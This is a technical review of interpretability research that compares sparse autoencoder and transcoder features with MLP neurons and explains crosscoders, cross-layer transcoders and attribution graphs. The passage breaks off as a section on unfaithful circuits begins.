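If a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour, some dictionary features may just be those neurons. Whether they are depends on what counts as a match. By the strictest standard, a feature matches a neuron if it responds to the same input pattern and writes in the same direction. By a looser standard, a feature matches if it is a sparse combination of neurons, so that the weights of a few neurons add up to roughly its own. The weakest standard is correlation, where the feature and a neuron only need to tend to be active on the same tokens.

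A feature's activity can correlate with a neuron's even when their weights differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at features in Gemma 3 4B whose activity depends on a token's position in a line of text, which helps a model predict line breaks. Of the eight clearest such features in layer 20, seven closely followed one neuron, and most of those also had similar weights to it. The eighth correlated above 0.7 with 462 neurons, but its encoder resembled none of theirs.

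Describing a feature as a combination of neurons can also mislead, and it helps explain the feature only if the combination has few neurons. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, but its output has only 2,304 dimensions, so practically any output direction equals some weighted sum of the neurons' directions.

SAEs on MLP activations are the easiest dictionaries to check, because each feature direction is a list of weights on neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. The paper excluded features that were almost never active, then measured how much of each remaining direction's squared weight fell on its most heavily weighted neurons. A single neuron dominated about 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons dominated another 4%. In the other 92%, the top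 ten neurons together held less than 35% of the squared weight. Some of this spread may not matter to the model, because the SAE also has to reconstruct the three quarters of the activations' dimensions that the layer's final projection discards.

| Units | Relation to the model's neurons |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | Identical |
| SNMF groups | Sparse combinations by construction |
| Neuron communities, IterD modules | Sets of neurons by construction, though IterD's are huge |
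| SAE features on MLP activations | Exact combinations, mostly of many neurons |
| Transcoder features, SAE features on MLP outputs | Some copy a neuron, and a few combine several; most have no known match |
| SAE features on the residual stream | At most a correlation with neurons in earlier layers, usually weak |

### The early evidence against a match

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. All earlier MLPs write to that stream, so the features might have just tracked neurons in those layers, which would have left little reason to train the SAEs. To check, they took a random subset of the roughly one million features in one SAE and correlated each with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected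 the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

A cutoff of 0.3 is fairly lenient. If a feature and a neuron are both rare on/off units, and the feature is active on a fraction r of the tokens that activate the neuron and nowhere else, their correlation is about √r. A feature active on a third of those tokens would have a correlation of 0.58, and the correlation would drop below 0.3 only if the fraction were below 9%. Most of the features in this SAE therefore can't be copies of neurons, though some could still represent one of a dozen concepts that a polysemantic neuron mixes together.

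Ye and colleagues compared weights instead of activity. For each of the 16,384 features in a transcoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the neuron with the most similar output direction. The cosine similarity was below 0.3 for 66% of the features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%. Conversely, 41% of the neurons had no feature with a similarity above 0.3. When they checked sample pairs by hand, they confirmed that features and neurons with similar directions usually have similar meanings.

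A human judge classed 28% of a sample of the features without a counterpart as responding to a concept rather than a surface pattern, so these features weren't gibberish. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The optimistic one is that the transcoder took neurons that mix several concepts and split them into simpler features, which need not point in the same direction as those neurons. The pessimistic one is that it created features that the MLP doesn't use. Their comparison can't distinguish between the two.

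### Matching a feature to a gated neuron

A fuller comparison has to include the encoder, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights and so no obvious encoder of its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive one for strong activations. The neuron computes aᵢ = φ(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h), and when it is strongly active, gᵢ · h is usually positive. For large positive numbers φ changes almost nothing, so

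aᵢ ≈ (gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input h raises aᵢ fastest:

(uᵢ · h) gᵢ + (gᵢ · h) uᵢ

If both products equal 3, this is 3(uᵢ + gᵢ). If gᵢ · h is 3 and uᵢ · h is −3, it is 3(uᵢ − gᵢ). Each neuron therefore has two *effective encoders*, uᵢ + gᵢ for positive activations and uᵢ − gᵢ for negative ones. The approximation is most accurate when the two products have similar magnitudes. Measurements on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly agree with the approximation.

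Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder is close to one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output direction. They count a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 as close, depending on the experiment. In most transcoders, the features fall into two groups: a tight cluster whose encoders and decoders both match a neuron's, and a larger group without this match. But the best cutoff between the groups ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, so the exact counts depend on which cutoff is used.

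Checking a feature's encoder as well as its decoder makes a big difference. The researchers sampled features whose decoders had a similarity of at least 0.8 to a neuron, then measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.22 for features with an encoder similarity between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.996 for those above 0.85. Ye and colleagues matched only output directions, so a few of the features in their 3.2% may be active on different tokens from the neurons they matched.

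Even a neuron feature matches its neuron only approximately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, even when the neuron counts as active only if it is among the layer's 32 strongest.

### Dictionary entries and activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are the results for one set of Gemma 3 transcoders, all with 262,144 features per layer. The first two columns of percentages describe a single layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over each half of the model, with a cutoff of 0.7:

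| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the 4B model's layer, 47 features are active on an average token, and about 30 of them are neuron features. A random draw of 47 features from the dictionary would include about four neuron features.

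This largely reconciles the new results with the old ones. Templeton and colleagues and Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, however rarely it was active, and by that count most features here don't match neurons either. But most of the features active in a late layer on a particular text do match neurons. Neuron features were also common in the late layers of attribution graphs. They made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for eight of the nine transcoders, compared with at most 33% in the first third.

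Differences in which layer and which part of the model each study examined explain more of the disagreement. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost no activations in the earliest layers and for more than half of them in layers past the middle. Ye and colleagues examined a layer exactly halfway through their model. The SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on the residual stream, to which attention also contributes, and nobody has repeated that test with features weighted by how often they are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the MLP outputs of layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They found that 4.4% of the features matched a neuron at a looser cutoff of 0.5, and that these features made up 19% of activations.

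The rise with model size is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute the growing share of the dictionary to the growing number of neurons, since the dictionary's size stays the same. But from 1B to 27B the number of neurons per layer only triples, from 6,912 to 21,504, while the dictionary share rises sixfold. Duplicates must account for part of the increase, because the 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features in that layer, while 21,504 neurons with two signs each allow only 43,008 distinct ones. The share of activations climbs steadily only in that single layer. Averaged over the second half of the model with the stricter cutoff, it shows no clear trend, at 48%, 53%, 43% and 55% in order of increasing model size.

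The share of activations that come from neuron features also depends on how the transcoder was trained. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the same layer as in the table, neuron features made up only about 20% of activations in a TopK transcoder of the same width that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, and about 47% in a JumpReLU one. Both figures use the 0.7 cutoff, which explains some of the gap from 63.8% but not the difference between the two transcoders.

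All 13 transcoders were trained on dense base models, which have no routed experts and no chat training. Two are cross-layer transcoders, whose features resemble neurons less the more they write to later layers. In a preliminary test on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 15.8% of a transcoder's features were neuron features, but only about a quarter of the layer's neurons had a corresponding feature.

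### Do the other features come back?

If an MLP uses a feature, a second training run ought to find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the pair's encoder and decoder similarities were both at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of their 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

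A feature can be easy to understand even if another training run doesn't find it. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on detection, but the feature's counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the test to pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 features active per token:

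| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten neuron features recurred, while only about 3% of the other features did in the middle row. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only a little over twice as many recurring features, so extra width mostly added features that depend on the starting weights. The two MLP-output SAEs were similar, with 83% of neuron features recurring but only 1.2% of the rest.

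JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. Of their 262,144 features, 13,000 were neuron features and 67,000 recurred, so at least 54,000 recurring features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. They are a serious exception to the paper's general conclusion that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, particularly as most of the public transcoders it studied use JumpReLU. Paulo and Belrose had also found that stability depends on the training method, with older ReLU SAEs more consistent across runs than TopK ones.

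A feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily noise either. Suppose four concepts occupy a four-dimensional space. One run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, while another learns (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every direction in one set has a similarity of plus or minus 0.5 with every direction in the other. No direction recurs at a similarity cutoff of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

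Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of something similar in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. A typical feature appeared in nearly all the runs or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Many responded to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Although the individual unstable features varied between runs, as a group they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable features, and largely the same dimensions in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

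So an unstable feature is a poor unit for explaining a model, even if the region it lies in is real. It is still unclear whether this also applies to transcoders, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not look for shared subspaces.

### Do the features compute what the MLP computes?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of every input coordinate. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned the right units, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁) and so on. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer. That takes one active feature instead of three, but the original network has no such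 unit.

The difference appears in the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that input, which measures the effect of a tiny change. On the repeated input, the part of the network's Jacobian that covers the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorised feature responds to the sum of the three inputs and writes to all three outputs, so the nine entries of its Jacobian are all equal. Treated as lists of nine numbers, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though the outputs agree exactly.

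Shabalin and Piotrowski use this similarity, which they call Jacobian alignment, to compare transcoders with real MLPs. On any one token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features:

J = Σᵢ dᵢeᵢᵀ

where dᵢ and eᵢ are again a feature's decoder direction and encoder row, and dᵢeᵢᵀ is the matrix of all products of their entries. Researchers can therefore keep some features, leave out the rest and measure the alignment again. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results for a public JumpReLU transcoder were:

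| Features kept | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|
| All | About 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | About 0.3 |
| All others | About 0.05 |

Six transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models showed much the same pattern in late layers except the last few, where the other features contributed more. Keeping an equal number of the MLP's own strongest neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than that of the full transcoders.

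We shouldn't expect an alignment of 1, because a few dozen features can't reproduce the combined effect of 10,240 neurons. Olah also argues that superposition blurs the Jacobian. If the model spreads one active feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian also picks up traces of the other concepts those neurons help represent, which a good dictionary should leave out. This could explain why the total alignment is only 0.3, but not why the features that aren't copies of neurons contribute so little.

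The test isn't biased against combinations of neurons, at least in a simple case. When n equally strong neurons with perpendicular weights are active, a feature that copies one of them has an alignment of 1/√n, and so does a feature whose encoder and decoder are the sums over all n neurons.

The Jacobian analysis can miss useful features because derivatives describe only tiny changes. A feature that captures what happens when the input moves far enough to switch a neuron on could be useful but not appear in the Jacobian. Testing for that would require changing features and comparing the effects with those of the real MLP, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not do in this experiment. Still, this analysis is their best evidence against the remaining features, because it comes from the JumpReLU transcoders whose features seem more stable.

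### Where training starts

Training usually starts each feature's encoder in a random direction. If the encoder is still close to that direction after training, the feature is largely a result of the random start. In the TopK transcoders of Shabalin and Piotrowski, the median similarity between an encoder's starting and final directions was about zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the other features. Training had therefore turned the encoders of neuron features completely away from their starting directions.

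This evidence overlaps heavily with the recurrence test, though the paper presents the two as separate. A feature that keeps much of its random starting direction will look different in the next run. In a JumpReLU transcoder with a similar starting scale, most features that were still active had rotated far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. The 0.48 may therefore reflect how TopK transcoders train more than it reflects the MLP.

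Because starting directions persist, the researchers also tried starting from neurons. They set every encoder row to the effective encoder of a randomly chosen neuron with 10% noise, set the decoder to zero and trained as usual. The share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a version with 32 active features per token, only about 30% were neuron features under the stricter definition, which applies a cutoff of 0.6 to both encoder and decoder similarity. This version had a slightly higher reconstruction error than an ordinary transcoder (0.209 against 0.195), but it disturbed the model's predictions slightly less (a KL divergence of 1.16 against 1.29) and had fewer dead features.

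Two quite different dictionaries can thus imitate the same MLP almost equally well. Neuron initialization makes features easier to trace back to the model, but the resemblance between features and neurons is not evidence that neurons are the right units, because the researchers built it in.

Ordinary training can also miss neurons it should copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. It had the same design and number of neurons as the original, so a perfect copy was possible. At a cutoff of 0.7, it recovered only 72.6% of the neurons, and a version with half as many neurons recovered 28.2%. Neurons with strong activations were the most likely to be copied. The lack of a matching feature is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

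### Addition

Aggregate counts don't show whether the two kinds of feature play the same part in a specific computation. A good test case is the set of 28 neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They make up 0.2% of the layer and perform much of the model's addition. Their activity rises and falls regularly as the numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A period of 10, for instance, tracks the last digit. The same neurons help with everyday questions, such as what time it will be in a given number of hours. The model's accuracy on that question was 86% normally, 79% with all the layer's other neurons set to zero, and 48% with only these 28 set to zero.

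Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to the same small set of output directions as these neurons. In a public transcoder with 131,072 features, they found 87. Of these, 63 had an output direction with a similarity above 0.7 to one of the 28 neurons, and 24 were less closely aligned. They then removed the contributions of different groups from the MLP's output:

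| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |

The transcoder evidently captures the same mechanism, mostly as neuron features. The 24 other features also carry part of the computation, since removing them along with the 63 lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are therefore too quick to regard them as artifacts of incomplete training, though they point out that only ten are active on addition prompts. The model can probably tolerate a moderate loss in these output directions, so the effect of removing the 24 would show only once the 63 are gone.

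### The colour red

In another case, a transcoder seems to improve on the neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were relevant, and none of them stood for red alone:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general.
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

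A TopK transcoder for this layer had several features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". One was a neuron feature for neuron 10102. The other two were sparse combinations, and the output direction of one was approximately

0.68 v₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 v₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 v₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 v₄₁₃₇

This sum has a similarity of 0.85 to the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense because a neuron for colours helps rule out "transparent", and the two extra neurons respond to the letter R and to syllables such as "rid" and "rig". The features also separated "red" from groups such as words about transparency or visibility among the tokens that most strongly activate neuron 5039.

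This result supports Ye and colleagues' optimistic explanation for unmatched features, as do the transcoder features for two-word phrases that neurons rarely isolate. But the result comes from one prompt and one transcoder. In the attribution graph of a public transcoder for the same layer, the only features for these three neurons were neuron features, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent", as its neuron does.

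A broader measurement suggests that such combinations may be common. In that public transcoder, when a feature was active, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, and at least one of the next three most similar neurons was among them 75% of the time. A given neuron would be among them about 1% of the time by chance. This shows that features and neurons with similar weights tend to be active together, but not that the neurons' weights add up to the feature's.

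Researchers can also train for sparse combinations directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a penalty that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. With the penalty, 67% of the features matched a single neuron above 0.6 on both sides, and the reconstruction error rose only from 0.195 to 0.213. But the penalty pulled features towards their closest neuron more than it produced true combinations. It also made the features less likely to be active together with the next three neurons.

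Separating the meanings of one neuron may not require a transcoder. For 50 neurons in layer 22, the researchers used k-means to divide the texts that activate each neuron into 16 clusters, based only on the activity of the other neurons. They then asked a language model to tell two of a neuron's clusters apart and assign a new text to the right one. The model was correct 93.3% of the time for k-means clusters, 93.7% for clusters based on one of the researchers' own transcoders, and 87.0% for clusters based on the public one.

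## What changes when a method covers all layers instead of one?

Most of the dictionaries described so far cover only one layer. If an early layer records in the residual stream that a text mentions Copenhagen, a researcher with a dictionary for every layer may find a Copenhagen feature in each one. Dictionaries that span layers are designed to represent it with a single feature.

People use "all layers" for three arrangements, which differ in what a feature reads and what it helps to reproduce:

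| Arrangement | A feature reads | It helps to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary for each layer | One layer | That layer only |
| Crosscoder | Several layers at once | The same layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

When each layer has its own dictionary, training doesn't connect the Copenhagen feature in layer 5 with the one in layer 6, so researchers have to match them afterwards. IterD's modules also span all layers, but they are only groups of neurons that the model already has.

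### Crosscoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the duplication with a five-layer example. Features 1 and 2 are present in every layer. The MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which then stays in the residual stream. An ideal crosscoder would find these three features, but separate SAEs would find 13, because features 1 and 2 appear five times each and feature 3 appears three times.

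In this example, two layers build feature 3 together. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. Both MLPs add to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers can each compute part of a feature, together acting much as one larger MLP would. A dictionary for either MLP alone would capture only part of the result.

A crosscoder computes one list of feature activations from all the layers together, then reconstructs each layer with its own decoder:

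f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ + b_enc)

x̂^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ f + b_dec^ℓ

where x^ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖x^ℓ − x̂^ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ × (Σ_ℓ ‖dᵢ^ℓ‖)

where dᵢ^ℓ is the direction that feature i writes at layer ℓ.

The factor in brackets determines how heavily the loss penalizes a feature for spanning several layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 in each of four layers. The factor adds the lengths to give 4, the same as for four separate features. An alternative is to join the four vectors end to end and take the length of the result, which is √4 = 2. This penalizes features that span several layers less, and according to Lindsey and colleagues it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features in the whole model. They still chose the sum, which keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and suits the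 search for features specific to one layer.

"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compared a crosscoder for the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the SAEs must have learned many duplicate features. The crosscoder also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model at a given error, partly because a crosscoder feature that writes to 18 layers counts only once. However, the SAEs needed only about half as much training computation to reach a given loss.

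Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions also changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong, so a method that identifies features by direction could fail to match them across layers. A crosscoder can track a feature through these changes because it uses a separate direction for the feature in each layer but one activation value for all layers.

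It is less clear whether crosscoder features draw on many layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters and measured each feature's spread across layers in two ways. Both measures divide the sum of eight per-layer values by the largest value, so 1 means that a single layer dominates and 8 means that all layers count equally. The average was above 7 when the values were the lengths of the decoder vectors, but only about 2 when they were the changes in the feature's activation after removing each layer in turn from the crosscoder's input.

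A typical feature therefore writes to nearly all eight layers but depends mainly on two. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a feature can pick up persistent information from any one layer. But features that drew on more layers tended to represent recognisable concepts, such as US states, while those that drew on fewer tended to detect digits or punctuation.

Demou and colleagues also built a variant that ties each feature's weights together across layers and masks random layers of its input during training. It reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%, and a language model rated 3 to 13 times as many of its features as coherent. Unlike the ordinary crosscoders, it also beat separate SAEs at probing for concepts.

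Crosscoders can also compare several versions of one model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained them on only the middle layer of models saved at different points in training. In Pythia 1B, it estimated how much each feature affected subject-verb agreement at three of these points. For a feature that detects plural nouns for people, the model saved at 1 billion training tokens accounted for 2% of the combined effect, the one at 4 billion for 68% and the one at 286 billion for 30%.

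### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads every layer at once is a poor tool for tracing causes, because its features can depend on late layers as much as on early ones. A CLT feature reads only one layer, and it has a separate decoder for each MLP output that it helps to reproduce. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the CLT as

f^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

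ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} f^k

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output y^ℓ. In a model with two layers, the output of layer 1 has to come from layer 1's features, but the output of layer 2 can come from the features of either layer.

All the encoders and decoders train together to minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × fᵢ)

The vector dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. This way of measuring length penalizes writing to several layers less, so writing to four layers counts as 2 instead of 4. Tanh is almost a straight line for small values and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The researchers set λ and c by hand.

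### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction, while attention runs as usual. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong and changes the input to later layers, so errors compound. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features. With this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched less often.

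*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this figure as half of the prompts from a large text collection, but Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the easiest tokens, where the match would probably be better, and those the model gets wrong.

To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps, and the CLT's reconstruction error at every layer and token. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed and add the errors to the CLT's output. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt, but the match isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because the added errors would make up for any failure.

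With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. For two features at the same token position, the direct influence of feature i on a later feature j through the residual stream is, apart from normalisation,

fᵢ × (Σ_ℓ dᵢ^ℓ) · eⱼ

where eⱼ is again the encoder row of feature j, and the sum runs from i's own layer to the last layer before j's. For an ordinary transcoder, the sum has a single term. Suppose fᵢ is 2 and feature i writes to three layers before j, with products dᵢ^ℓ · eⱼ of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The influence is then 2 × 1 = 2. A per-layer transcoder can write only at i's own layer, so any further influence on j would have to pass through features in the layers between. Attention heads add more terms, each multiplied by the recorded attention weights along its path.

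An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the prompt tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. No arrows lead into an error node, because the CLT does not model how the error arises.

Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the arrows' signs and scale the values of the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the scaled values along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence and the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. That leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows. They call these thresholds arbitrary, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs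 with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% and 95%.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. One leads from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the approximate size was still right. An answer ending in 8 would fit the model adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

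The graph can't explain anything that the method freezes. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally" by induction. The graph shows arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

### How complete are the graphs?

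*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. *Graph completeness* is the share of arrows into each node that come from features or tokens instead of errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The *graph replacement score* is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features. Both scores weight arrows by their strength, and the best score is 1.

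Graph completeness is unrelated to the circuit completeness that Marks et al. and Arora et al. measured, for which the ideal score was 0. The graph scores can be calculated without intervening on the model.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. Graph completeness is then 0.8, however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if the output is two steps from the prompt and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if it is four steps away. A method with longer paths therefore gets a lower replacement score even if it explains each step equally well.

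Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLT with per-layer transcoders for the same 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Graph completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The path lengths appear beside example graphs for an analogy about capital cities, and the scores appear beside example graphs for a sentence about patent examiners.

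The CLT's completeness is only slightly higher (0.80 against 0.78), but its paths are shorter (2.3 steps against 3.7). If completeness is the share explained at each step, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual 0.61 and 0.37. This calculation is rough and combines figures from two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mostly from its shorter paths and shouldn't count as a separate advantage.

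The table also compares dictionaries with equal numbers of features, although a CLT feature has many more decoder weights. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others.

Scores from different projects are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These CLTs aren't necessarily better than Anthropic's, because the models differ and the prompts may be easier. In one of the library's examples, the task is to give the opposite of "large", whereas Ameisen and colleagues tested on prompts where the model's predictions were uncertain.

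Lower reconstruction error doesn't always come with higher scores either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the SAE design that scored highest on both measures had a slightly larger reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE (0.167 versus 0.162).

### Seven steps or one?

The correct completion of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

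The repetition in the original model may compensate for growth in the residual stream. In many models, the stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer divides it by its size before reading it. A vector of length 1 is a tenth of a stream of length 10 but only a hundredth of a stream of length 100. The model therefore has to keep amplifying "Copenhagen" so that later layers can still read it.

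If the layers only pass the fact along, the chain repeats a single fact, and the CLT's description is better. It is also more robust, because if one layer's transcoder lacks a Copenhagen feature, the chain breaks and the researcher can't follow it back to the prompt.

But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way too, the CLT predicts the right answer but misrepresents how the model reaches it. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that features of this kind probably give a causal description that differs from what happens in the model.

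Researchers can check a graph by changing features in the original model, but this is harder when a feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's output causes part of layer 3's output in the original model. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers would count that part twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers.

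As they point out, this almost guarantees that the direct arrows pass the test, because the altered outputs reach the next feature through the same fixed weights that the graph uses. Only effects further along a path therefore provide a real test.

On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. A second test compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate on direction, so this test doesn't show which kind of graph is closer to the model.

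### Can training reward a skipped step?

Lange and co-authors argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that the training objective itself encourages CLTs to leave out steps. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

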